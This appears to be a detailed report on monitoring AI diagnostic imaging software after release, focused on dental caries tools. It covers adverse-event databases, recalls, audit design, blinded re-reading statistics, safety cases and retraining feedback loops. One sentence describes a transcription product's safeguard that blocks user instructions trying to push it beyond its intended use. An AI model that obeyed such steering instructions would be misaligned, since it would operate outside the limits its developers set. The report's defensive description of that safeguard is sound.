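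A defender of the software could still argue that these errors rarely hurt anyone. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found incident reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. If dentists delete the false marks and find the missed decay themselves, no patient is harmed and there is nothing to report, so having only three reports would suggest that clinician review works.

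But the count would be just as low if dentists missed the same disease the software missed, which the endodontists in the test by Allihaibi and colleagues often did. The database doesn't show whether dentists corrected the software's errors or nobody noticed them.

Clinicians also may not report the errors they do notice. The radiologist Hugh Harvey, who works with Hardian, discussed this at a European radiology congress in March 2026. He estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in perhaps up to 5% to 10% of their reports, many of them harmless (Carey, 2026, *What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings?*). The estimate has no published data behind it. It is plausible, though somewhat above the measured rates for lung clots, which were 3.3% in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues and 2.2% at Northwell Health.

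When a clinician disagrees with the software, the software is also not necessarily wrong. If clinicians disagreed with it on 5% of 100,000 scans, it would be wrong in about 1,250 of those 5,000 cases if their overrides were as unreliable as in the Barrett's oesophagus experiment, and in about 4,400 if they were as reliable as at Northwell. Even 1,250 is far more than the handful of reports in MAUDE for all the software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans.

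Clinicians have several reasons not to report. Some radiologists at the congress worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them, and Harvey doubted that busy radiologists would search a manual for an email address to report one case. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* adds that staff may not connect an event with the device or know how to report it. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors who ignore a program they find useless. These doctors have no reason to call this a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA never hear about it.

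Unreported errors are therefore the better explanation for most of the lack of reports, but this doesn't mean that clinicians and manufacturers are breaking the law. Hardian argues that a missed cancer should count as an event that must be reported, since it could lead to serious harm or death. That argument is much weaker for missed early decay. A dental product could make thousands of errors that matter to patients without any of them clearly meeting the legal threshold for reporting.

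### A device that did attract reports

Reports can accumulate when the harm is sudden and physical. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The device had been on sale for about three years when its maker announced in 2021 that it had added AI. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before then, and has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

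According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

These reports are unconfirmed and don't establish what part the AI played. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, replied that they show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to roughly 25, but Reuters doesn't say how many operations were performed, so wider use could explain part of the increase. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The increase is a good reason to investigate the device, but it can't show that AI made it more dangerous.

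Missed diagnoses occasionally reach the database too. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that the device had missed only one event, and that problems displaying the data had caused some of the other reports. The company declined to explain each incident fully, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

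According to another report, Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labelled parts of the fetus wrongly. The report didn't mention any harm to a patient, and the program's owner said it did not indicate a safety issue. A dentist could report a false mark in the same way.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Only about 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

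### What recalls add

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a device that violates FDA law. It can be a software fix, so the product doesn't necessarily leave the market. Recalls can reveal problems that users never reported, because manufacturers also find faults themselves.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

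The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls.

One such difference is whether the product includes hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Recalls affected 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of stand-alone software devices.

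Ren and colleagues also found more recalls among devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%). The gap was much smaller in a statistical model that accounted for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical device with hardware and no reported problems, the model estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The link between missing clinical tests and recalls is therefore suggestive. The two studies don't confirm it independently, because they drew on much the same list of devices.

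The same data show how little an absence of reports proves. The published table gives this breakdown:

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in MAUDE | 14 | 38 | 52 |
| No reports in MAUDE | 29 | 822 | 851 |

Of the devices with reports, 27% were recalled, compared with 3.4% of those without, so a report is a useful warning. But two-thirds of the recalled devices had no report in MAUDE. Ren and colleagues searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports, and some of the reports they found may have been filed after the recall.

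The absence of recalls for the dental software's category is also weak evidence of safety, because Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. If a dental company adjusted a threshold after complaints about false marks, the change might never appear in the recall database.

### What a low count can support

MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so a count of reports can't be turned into a rate of harm. The share of events that people report is also unknown. Suppose one product causes 1,000 serious errors a year and users report 0.2% of them, while another causes ten and users report 20%. Both would have two reports. If the first product's manufacturer made reporting easier, the product's count would rise even if its software had improved.

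The low count of three reports is some evidence that dental image software doesn't often cause sudden, obvious injuries, because the TruDi case suggests that such injuries would have led to more reports. It is not evidence that the software's marks are accurate, that dentists catch its errors or that one company's product is safer than another's.

Better estimates would require results from many patients, including those for whom nothing seemed to go wrong. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on how their products perform and on changes in where they are used. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit organisation, is looking for American hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. That could help provide some of the missing results for radiology, but it may do less for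 dentistry because most dentists work outside hospitals.

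## How a clinic can collect and check disagreements: the British radiologists' guidance of 2026

A clinic can look for the software's errors itself, because it already has the X-rays, the software's output and its own records. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, sets out a four-step procedure for finding them. The College wrote it for hospital radiology and cancer departments in the National Health Service (NHS), but most of it would also suit a dental practice. Its main weakness is that its model audit never re-examines images that both the clinician and the software classified as normal.

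### The four steps

The College begins with an inventory. Since October 2024, British regulations have required healthcare providers to list any software that helps them interpret images made with X-rays or other ionising radiation. The list gives each product's maker, name and current version, and the years in which the provider first installed the product and the current version.

The software version matters because an update can change the results for the same patient. The College describes an audit of a program that measures lung nodules, small growths that are sometimes cancer. The old and new versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

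Next, the clinic decides what to monitor under three headings: people (whether everyone uses the software as intended), process (whether the software analyses every relevant image promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). If decay goes unnoticed in a dental practice, the dentist may have looked only at the teeth the software marked, the X-ray may never have reached the software, or the software may have missed the decay. The practice needs to know which of these happened before it complains to the maker.

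The third step is to collect data. The College recommends comparing the software's output with pathology results or the patient's outcome where possible, and otherwise with the radiologist's report or later images. It also recommends tracking how often clinicians and software disagree, and whether they do so in ways that affect patients.

A study from Mainz in Germany compared three commercial programs with pathology results from 152 patients with lung nodules. According to DI Europe's *AI after deployment* (2026), the programs generally detected the nodules well but varied considerably in how they classified them. In some small subgroups, false negative rates reached 70% to 100%. But pathology results exist only for nodules that someone found and sampled, so even this comparison can't include nodules that everyone missed.

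Finally, staff discuss the errors they find at regular meetings, ask the maker to investigate changes in performance, and report adverse incidents to the regulator themselves. At one breast-screening site, the software began flagging nearly half of all mammograms, three times as many as before, after a routine upgrade to the X-ray system. The site adjusted the software's threshold for the new images, and the rate returned to normal.

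Counting flags revealed that problem without anyone having to decide which flags were wrong. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the stability of software's output in this way when the correct diagnoses aren't yet known. A dental practice could count marks per bitewing each week and investigate a sudden change after buying a new X-ray sensor. But a steady count wouldn't show that the marks were accurate.

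### A child's scan that the software did not prioritise

One of the College's appendices uses a hypothetical case to discuss misdiagnosis in children. A hospital uses software to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child with bleeding in the brain is scanned, but the software isn't approved for children and doesn't prioritise the scan. The radiographer who takes the scan sees the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming the software will flag it. A radiologist finds the bleeding several hours later.

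The hospital keeps using the software for adults and starts putting every child's head scan at the top of the list. The College also advises hospitals to ask the maker to confirm in writing which patients a product is suitable for.

Nobody in this case rejects a wrong result, so a log of rejections would contain nothing about the child. A dental practice could have a similar problem if it checked children's X-rays with software that the maker had tested only on adults. The dentist might assume an unmarked tooth is healthy when the software had never been trained to assess children's teeth.

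### The pneumothorax audit

Another appendix gives a protocol, but no results, for auditing software that looks for a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The hospital first runs the software in "shadow mode", in which clinicians can't see its output. Auditors then count the confirmed cases that the software flagged but the radiologist's report missed, and divide that number by the total number of confirmed cases. The College calls the result the enhanced detection rate. The hospital repeats the audit once clinicians can see the output, to check whether they now find more cases.

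In the simple version of the protocol, staff review every X-ray that the software flagged, which gives the software's positive predictive value but doesn't reveal any cases it missed. In the fuller version, a program searches the radiologists' reports for pneumothorax, and experts examine the cases where the report and the software disagree. If neither found a pneumothorax, the protocol counts the X-ray as a true negative without further review.

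This can make the software appear better than it is. Suppose 50 patients have a pneumothorax. The software and the radiologists both find 38, the software alone finds three, the radiologists alone find four, and both miss five. The audit includes only the 45 cases that were found, of which the software found 41, so the measured sensitivity is 91%. The true sensitivity is 41 out of 50, or 82%. Experts could estimate the difference by re-reading a random sample of the X-rays that both had called normal.

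The College also suggests investigating further if, for example, the rate of disagreement rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. Whether chance could explain such a rise depends on the number of X-rays. With 100 in each audit, the rise is from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2). With 1,000 in each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

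### A reject button in the image viewer

At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, the consultant Sergey Morozov described a pilot project by the radiologist Peter Mildenberger. It aims to let radiologists reject a wrong AI result in the system they use to view images. Carey's report on the session gives no results from the pilot. Morozov stressed that someone would have to check what the radiologists rejected. Checking is essential because only a quarter of the overrides in the Barrett's oesophagus experiment were correct.

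Some radiologists at the session feared that others could use a recorded disagreement against them. Hugh Harvey replied that trends matter more than single cases, and Morozov said that a department's culture and leadership influence how people regard disagreement. Neither answer removes the legal worry, because a lawsuit usually concerns a single patient.

Busy radiologists rarely write to makers, so Harvey wanted makers to accept reports on individual cases from within the radiologist's usual system, either directly or through the companies that supply the image viewers.

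Even a convenient button may not produce a representative record. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, ten of whom were not yet monitoring their software. One pointed out that users tend to click on errors and ignore correct results. Another objected that clicking a button for every case defeats the purpose of software meant to save time. A third had found that colleagues kept giving feedback only if they regularly heard what came of it.

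If dentists click only on errors, a mark without a click may be one they accepted or one they never looked at. IHE, an organisation that develops ways for medical computer systems to exchange information, addresses this in a technical standard published for trial use, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025). The standard gives each finding a code showing whether a clinician accepted, modified, rejected, added or didn't assess it. Rejected findings disappear from the normal clinical view, but quality reviewers can still retrieve them.

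IHE specifies that performance figures require a record of every error, including missed findings. The standard can store a missed finding only if a clinician notices it and adds it. It also leaves others to check the clinicians' assessments, which IHE warns are of limited use for retraining if unchecked.

### One complaint, one unusual reader and a wider pattern

According to Harvey, if every radiologist in a department consistently disagrees with the software, the software probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may lie with that radiologist.

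Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic in the United States has encountered both kinds of problem with its own imaging programs. Radiologists using four of the programs can click to accept a result, send it for correction or reject it. In one week, a program that measures body composition received far more clicks than usual. Most of the extra clicks came from a new user who wanted another program's results and was clicking on this program's by mistake. The team explained the correct procedure and improved its training material.

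In the other case, staff repeatedly reported that a program for outlining arteries in the head and neck had failed. The failures seemed unrelated until the team analysed a year's worth together and found that the program tended to fail on very large images and thin slices, which new scanners often produced. The team stopped sending it such images and developed a new model. These failures were easier to notice than missed decay because the program produced no output.

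Suppose five dentists in a practice each normally reject 10% of the software's marks. If all five start rejecting 35% after the practice buys a new sensor, the likely cause is the sensor or the way the software handles its images. If only one does, that dentist may need training or may be treating different patients. The dentist may also be the only one checking the marks carefully, so someone should adjudicate a sample of the rejections before deciding who is at fault.

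The practice also needs enough marks for the comparison. A dentist who has seen only a few could look unusually sceptical by chance, as could many of the radiologists in the lung-clot record.

### What a British dental practice should do

The NHS has a safety standard, DCB0160, for organisations that introduce health software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* includes primary care organisations in its scope, which should cover dental practices that treat NHS patients. At present, organisations must "have regard to" the standard, which is a weaker duty than complying with it.

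The Care Quality Commission, which inspects healthcare providers in England, explains the standard to family doctors in *GP mythbuster 109*. A practice needs a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician trained in the risks of digital systems. It also needs a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the practice reduces the risk. A dental practice's log could include the risk that dentists stop examining unmarked teeth, the rule that they read each X-ray before switching on the marks, and the results of audits that test whether the rule works.

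The standard may soon change. NHS England's focus groups in 2025 found gaps in the standard's coverage of AI and said its requirements for monitoring installed software needed strengthening. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, a consultation on improving the standard was due to close on 11 September 2026.

Anyone can report a problem to the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, through its Yellow Card scheme. Health professionals in Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate reporting systems, according to the MHRA's *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device*. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Reporting safety issues about medical devices to the MHRA* describes reporting as best practice for users, not a legal duty, and advises users to tell the software's developer as well.

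The British definition of an adverse incident is broad. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* quotes it as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. The regulator's examples of software problems include false positive and false negative results. A needless filling after a false mark would count, though it might not meet the American threshold of serious injury.

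It is less clear whether to report a false mark that the dentist rejects before it affects the patient. At the error rate in the Cyprus test of Diagnocat, a practice that took 2,000 bitewings a year would get about 1,540 false marks, far too many to report one by one. The practice could instead report each incident that affected a patient and summarise any recurring fault. *MHRA adverse incident reporting*, advice from the British Society of Interventional Radiology, says that apparently minor incidents can become more significant when combined with similar reports.

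In *Top 10 frequently asked questions on AI in dentistry*, Rattan (2026) tells dentists to document in the patient's record why they accepted or overrode the software, and to report significant discrepancies through the product's feedback process.

### Auditing the surfaces that the software left unmarked

To find misses, the practice has to re-read surfaces that the software called sound. Suppose 4% of them are decayed, close to the 52 out of 1,322 (3.9%) in the Cyprus test. If the practice re-reads 500 at random, it should find about 20 decayed surfaces:

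500 × 0.04 = 20

Those 52 misses were 4% of the unmarked surfaces but 27% of all the decay in the Cyprus test. When most surfaces are healthy, even a small error rate among the unmarked ones can mean that a large share of the decay was missed.

The audit's result will vary by chance. If the true rate is 4%, about 95% of samples would contain between 12 and 29 decayed surfaces. A practice that found 20 could therefore conclude only that its rate was probably between 2.6% and 6.1%. Finding 30 the following year wouldn't be good evidence that the software had got worse.

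This calculation assumes that the surfaces are independent, but a patient with one decayed surface is more likely to have others. Ten surfaces from one mouth therefore provide less information than one surface from each of ten patients. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of surfaces from each patient, and *ρ* measures how similar surfaces in the same mouth are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). Dividing 500 by the design effect gives the number of independent surfaces that would provide as much information. The table uses an assumed *ρ* of 0.1 and a result of 20 decayed surfaces.

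| How the practice chooses 500 surfaces | Equivalent number of independent surfaces | 95% confidence interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 500 patients | 500 | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| 5 from each of 100 patients | 357 | 2.4% to 6.6% |
| 25 from each of 20 patients | 147 | 1.8% to 8.5% |

Choosing five surfaces from each of 100 patients gives a much better estimate than the last option, but it takes more work because staff must open 100 patients' records instead of 20.

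### Hiding the marks and checking the re-reader

The re-reader should not see the software's marks or the first dentist's findings. In Amsterdam, dentists reported less decay when they could see which surfaces the software had left unmarked, and the same could happen in an audit. Even with the marks hidden, the re-reader would know the software's answer if the sample contained only unmarked surfaces, so the practice should mix in some that the software marked.

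This requires a clean copy of each X-ray. The Royal College of Radiologists warns in a draft on training, *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, that nobody can "unsee" marks that are permanently part of an image. It prefers marks that the viewer can switch off.

Hiding the marks doesn't prevent the re-reader's own mistakes. When Boldt and colleagues tested examiners on extracted teeth, the examiners found 56.5% of the decay and wrongly reported decay on 4.4% of healthy surfaces. A re-reader with the same error rates would find about 11 of the 20 decayed surfaces and wrongly report decay on about 21 of the 480 healthy ones. The audit would appear to show 32 misses, about two-thirds of them false. The re-reader might find fewer than 11, because decay that the software missed is often hard for people to see too.

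A second re-reader could check the 32 surfaces, mixed with others to hide which were in question. A dentist could then examine the patients and compare their next routine X-rays. Patients with confirmed decay could also get treatment they might otherwise have missed.

The practice can then compare the confirmed misses with the original dental records to see how many the dentists caught, which it can't learn from a count of rejected marks. If dentists had recorded 12 of 20 misses, their review caught 60% of the software's misses in the sample, and neither the dentists nor the software found the other eight.

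### What an audit of rejected marks would miss

As an example, suppose dentists had used Diagnocat on the Cyprus X-rays and rejected 60 of its 218 marks, 50 of them correctly. The software's 129 errors would be distributed like this:

| Surfaces | Number | Software errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that dentists rejected | 60 | 50 false marks |
| Marks that dentists accepted | 158 | 27 false marks |
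| Surfaces without a mark | 1,322 | 52 misses |

An audit of the rejected marks would find 50 of the 129 errors (39%). It wouldn't find any of the 27 false marks that dentists accepted, which could lead to needless treatment, or any of the 52 misses. A practice therefore needs random samples of rejected marks, accepted marks and unmarked surfaces. It also needs to report the three groups separately, because a combined error rate would depend on how many surfaces it sampled from each group.

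### What a small practice lacks

The College expects medical physicists, engineers and computer staff to help with monitoring, and tells each department to make one person responsible for it. A small dental practice may have only two dentists and a receptionist. If one dentist rejects 10% of the software's marks and the other rejects 40%, the practice has no larger group to compare them with, so it can't tell which rate is unusual. Neither dentist earns fees while re-reading old X-rays, and even some of the hospital radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed had no paid time for monitoring.

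Outside help could make up for some of this. CQC suggests that family doctors without the necessary expertise seek advice from local NHS bodies or a specialist company. Two dental practices could also re-read each other's X-rays, if they had a lawful and secure way to share them.

British evidence is also scarce. The General Dental Council, which regulates dentists in the UK, published a review of 45 international studies of AI in dental services, none of them from the UK (GDC, 2025). Some British studies exist, including the London photograph test, but a practice may find little published evidence about the product it uses in patients like its own.

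A shared registry could help by combining results from many practices. The College's registry lets hospitals find others using the same product, but according to Chow and colleagues, it did not collect performance data in 2025. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry aims to monitor performance. *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024) describes how hospitals send the registry the software's results and the radiologists' final reports.

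If 50 dental practices each re-read 100 unmarked surfaces, one per patient, and found decay in 4% overall, the confidence interval would narrow to about 3.5% to 4.6%, assuming the practices had similar miss rates. If practices also reported the software version and X-ray sensor, the registry could show whether a fault occurred in one practice or wherever dentists used the same combination. But decay that both the software and the dentist missed would still look like a correct result, so practices would also have to send the results of blinded re-reading.

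## How clinicians' corrections enter a maker's safety case

A dental practice that finds a fault in its software can work around it, but only the maker can correct the product for everyone. The maker first has to decide whether the fault makes the product less safe than it had believed. It can check the fault against its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

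A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For an invented program that marks decay on adults' bitewings, the main claim might be that patients face no unacceptable risk of needless or delayed treatment if their dentists follow the instructions. The maker could support it like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software makes few errors | The test images resemble those in ordinary practices | Sensitivity and specificity for each sensor and type of surface |
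| The dentist will catch errors | Dentists read the X-ray first, know the patient and can change the marks | Reader studies on images where the software was wrong |
| The maker will correct errors that recur | Corrections and audits reveal patterns | Adjudicated samples and tests of new versions |

A maker's safety case depends heavily on the claim that dentists will catch the software's errors. In the Cyprus test, Diagnocat made 77 false marks and 52 misses on 100 bitewings. If dentists caught 90% of these errors, about 13 would remain. If they caught 90% of the false marks but only 35% of the misses, about 42 would remain, 34 of them misses. The 35% figure is the share of Diagnocat's missed root-tip lesions that endodontists found in the test by Allihaibi and colleagues. A safety case that uses one catch rate for both kinds of error can therefore badly misstate how many errors remain.

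### Evidence for and against the dentist's check

To support this claim, the maker needs results from images on which the software was wrong. A rise in average accuracy, like the one in Overjet's reader study, isn't enough. The maker should test dentists similar to its customers, have them read comparable images with and without the software, and report false marks and misses separately. It also has to identify the misses using better evidence than the same X-ray.

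The test needs at least 29 errors for the maker to be 95% confident that dentists catch more than 90% of such errors. The dentists would have to catch all 29, because a catch rate of 90% would produce 29 successes in a row less than 5% of the time. If they miss one, the test needs 46 errors. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Similar marks on images from one sensor would not be independent.

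Safety engineers call evidence that would overturn a claim a defeater. A planted-error experiment in which dentists adopted the software's mistakes, as radiologists did when reading mammograms, would defeat this claim directly. Other findings would show that the evidence does not support the claim. For example, a reader study in which dentists examined each X-ray before seeing the marks is weak evidence about practices where the marks appear immediately. The maker should write down in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim, because it will be tempted to explain them away afterwards.

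A maker could object that this standard is too strict, since dentists make mistakes without software too. Similarly, in trials run by the MHRA, some experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes (*AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). The objection is reasonable, but it changes the maker's claim from "the dentist will catch errors" to "patients do no worse than they would without the software". The second claim needs its own evidence, and the Amsterdam study, in which experienced dentists found less decay with the software, counts against it.

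### What the AI Airlock found about human oversight

The claim can also become false after release, even if the software never changes. In the AI Airlock, the MHRA and makers test how the rules for medical AI work on real products. The second phase led the MHRA to warn that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, because users may check less carefully once they trust a product.

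One of the products, TORTUS, writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. Its precision in real use was 0.989, or roughly one error in 90 items. Workshop participants expected clinicians to relax their checks of such reliable output, but this expectation was not based on measurements. The makers of TORTUS write in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) that finding invented or out-of-scope content still depends largely on compulsory review by the user.

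In the pilot phase, the company Newton's Tree used its monitoring system, FAMOS, to review 180 reports at two hospital sites, and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience among the contributing factors. Two sites are too few to show how common over-reliance is, but the result shows that a maker can look for it without waiting for an injury. The MHRA also concluded that users and manufacturers underuse the existing channels for reporting incidents.

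Participants in the second phase suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on a review and how much they edit. A dental product could record both automatically. But these are indirect signals, because a dentist who spends five seconds on a bitewing may be careless or have an easy image. A maker could find out what a short review means by comparing review times with the results of blinded re-reading.

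TORTUS also showed that tests before release aren't enough to establish whether a safeguard helps in practice. One of its safeguards blocks instructions that try to push the program outside its intended use. It worked well in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users rarely gave such instructions. A reader study could mislead a maker in the same way if its planted errors were unlike the ones dentists meet.

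### An invented correction, from the practice to a new version

In England, makers of health software follow the safety standard DCB0129, the counterpart of the standard for practices, DCB0160. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says that developers are legally required to follow DCB0129. The service explains elsewhere that the standard applies even if the maker already follows ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. According to NHS England, the requirements of DCB0129 include a clinical safety officer, safety documents and a proportionate process for managing risk.

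The following case is invented. Over three months, dentists reject 180 of the 600 marks (30%) that a caries program draws beside fillings on images from one make of sensor. They reject 8% of such marks on images from other sensors. No dentist writes to the maker, and each practice sees only a few of the marks. The maker notices the pattern because its records show which sensor took each image.

DCB0129 requires the maker to collect and review safety concerns after release, and to keep a log of safety incidents and how it resolved them. The *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023) of BSMHFT, an NHS trust, lists this log alongside the safety case and its reports. The maker has to review a cluster of rejected marks as a safety concern, though a single rejected mark isn't necessarily an incident.

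**Updating the hazard log.** The maker must identify the hazard, estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It adds this entry to its hazard log:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software marks healthy tissue beside a filling as decay |
| Suspected cause | The sensor sharpens edges, which leaves a dark band beside bright fillings |
| Possible harm | The dentist replaces a sound filling and removes healthy tissue |
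| Existing control | The dentist checks the mark |
| Strength of that control | Unknown, because rejections show only the errors that dentists noticed |

**Adjudicating a sample.** The standard doesn't prescribe adjudication, but the maker can't estimate the risk properly without it. Independent experts examine 100 of the rejected marks and 100 of the accepted ones. They first read each X-ray without the software's marks or the dentist's decision, then consult later images and treatment notes where these exist. They find that 80 of the rejected marks and 25 of the accepted marks were false. Applied to all 600 marks, those rates give:

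| Dentist's decision | Marks | False | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 180 | 144 | 36 |
| Accepted | 420 | 105 | 315 |
| Total | 600 | 249 | 351 |

Dentists caught 144 of the 249 false marks, or 58%. If the safety case assumed that they would catch 90%, the sample shows that assumption was wrong for these images, even allowing for chance. A maker that examined only the rejections would have confirmed the fault in its software but kept a false claim about its users. DCB0129 requires the maker to consider how new information affects the safety case as well as the product.

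The maker must consider ways to reduce the risk and check whether each would create a new hazard. Hiding every mark beside a filling on this sensor's images would remove 249 false marks but also 351 correct ones. A warning in the instructions would keep the correct marks but depend on the check that has just performed badly. The maker sends a warning immediately and starts training a new version on images from the sensor, which experts label for this purpose.

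**Testing the new version.** The maker must verify that the fix works on X-rays from patients whose images were not used in training. It includes X-rays from other sensors in case the change has made the software worse on those. The first attempt cuts false marks on the affected sensor by two-thirds, but on the other sensors the detection rate for decay beside fillings falls by three percentage points. This exceeds the two-point limit the maker set before testing, so it tries again, and the second attempt passes.

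The more versions the maker tests on the same images, the more the best score would tend to overstate that version's true sensitivity. Suppose the maker tried 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 75%, on 200 decayed surfaces. If their scores varied independently, the best score would average about 81% by chance. Real versions of one program resemble each other, which reduces this effect, but the maker should still keep some images for a single final test.

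DCB0129 requires a formal review before delivery, and the maker must issue a new safety case report if the change alters the clinical risk. Practices depend on this report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets requirements for suppliers, requires documents good enough for the organisation installing the software to make its own informed risk assessment. An honest report would include the 58% figure, so that practices know how often dentists overlooked these false marks.

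The maker must keep collecting and reviewing concerns after it releases the new version. Suppose dentists now reject 10% of marks beside fillings on the affected sensor. The software may have improved, or dentists may have become less critical, as may have happened with the lung-clot software. The maker has to adjudicate another sample of accepted marks to find out which.

### How retraining can return errors to the software

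In the example, the maker paid experts to label its new training images. It could have saved that money by using the dentists' decisions as labels, treating every accepted mark as decay and everything else as healthy. But the dentists had seen the software's marks before they decided, so whenever they adopted one of its errors, that error would have entered the training data as a correct label.

The invented example based on the Cyprus test, in which dentists rejected 60 of Diagnocat's 218 marks, 50 of them correctly, shows how this could happen. If they also added none of the decay it had missed, the maker would have these training labels:

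| Recorded response | Label | Surfaces | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark accepted | Decay | 158 | 27 |
| Mark rejected | Healthy | 60 | 10 |
| No mark and no comment | Healthy | 1,322 | 52 |

A new version of the software that reproduced the labels perfectly would make 89 errors instead of 129, because it would raise fewer false alarms. But it would also find less decay, identifying 131 of the 193 decayed surfaces (68%) where the old version found 141 (73%). If the maker tested the new version on labels collected in the same way, its measured sensitivity would still be 100%.

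More than half of the wrong labels come from treating a dentist's lack of comment as agreement. The maker could avoid this error by not labelling surfaces that have neither a mark nor a comment. But the software would then learn only from surfaces it had marked and any decay that dentists had added, so it would learn little about the decay it misses. To learn about that decay, the maker needs labels from people who read the X-rays without seeing the software's marks and, where available, from better scans or opened teeth.

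The AI Airlock encountered a related problem in its pilot phase. Philips Healthcare generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports with a language model, and the evaluation included using a language model to judge such output. The MHRA used the term "circularity" for the risk that the judging model might reinforce errors and biases instead of checking them independently. A dentist is a more independent judge than a second language model, but becomes less independent after seeing the software's answer.

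A British dental project intends to build a similar loop. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, is paying for software that collects dentists' annotations of X-rays and helps dentists find disease. The software can detect 18 categories, some of which are not diseases. TAIR Lab's *AI-assisted Dental Disease Detection with Radiography* describes the goal as a "positive feedback loop", in which better diagnosis leads to better annotations, which then improve the model.

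Using dentists' annotations to improve the model is attractive because paying experts to label even a small part of the UK's dental X-rays, which TAIR Lab puts at 46 million a year, would be expensive. Whether the annotations improve the model depends on when dentists make them. If dentists annotate before they see the model's marks, or with the help of later evidence, they can correct the model. If they edit its marks, they may reinforce its errors, especially its omissions. The project's description doesn't specify which they will do.

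Even biased corrections can help a maker decide which images an expert should review. In the invented case, the dentists' rejections led the maker to one sensor and one type of surface, which it might never have found by labelling random X-rays. This works even when many of the dentists' individual decisions are wrong, as long as the decisions form a pattern.

### Test images that the maker doesn't control

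A maker that uses its own labels for both training and testing can overlook the same errors in both. To address this, the American Dental Association calls for an independent dataset based on known diagnoses from validated sources in its Technical Report No. 1109:2025, on evaluating software for two-dimensional dental images. A third party that doesn't make AI would keep the dataset, and dentists, developers and regulators could use it to compare products on the same images.

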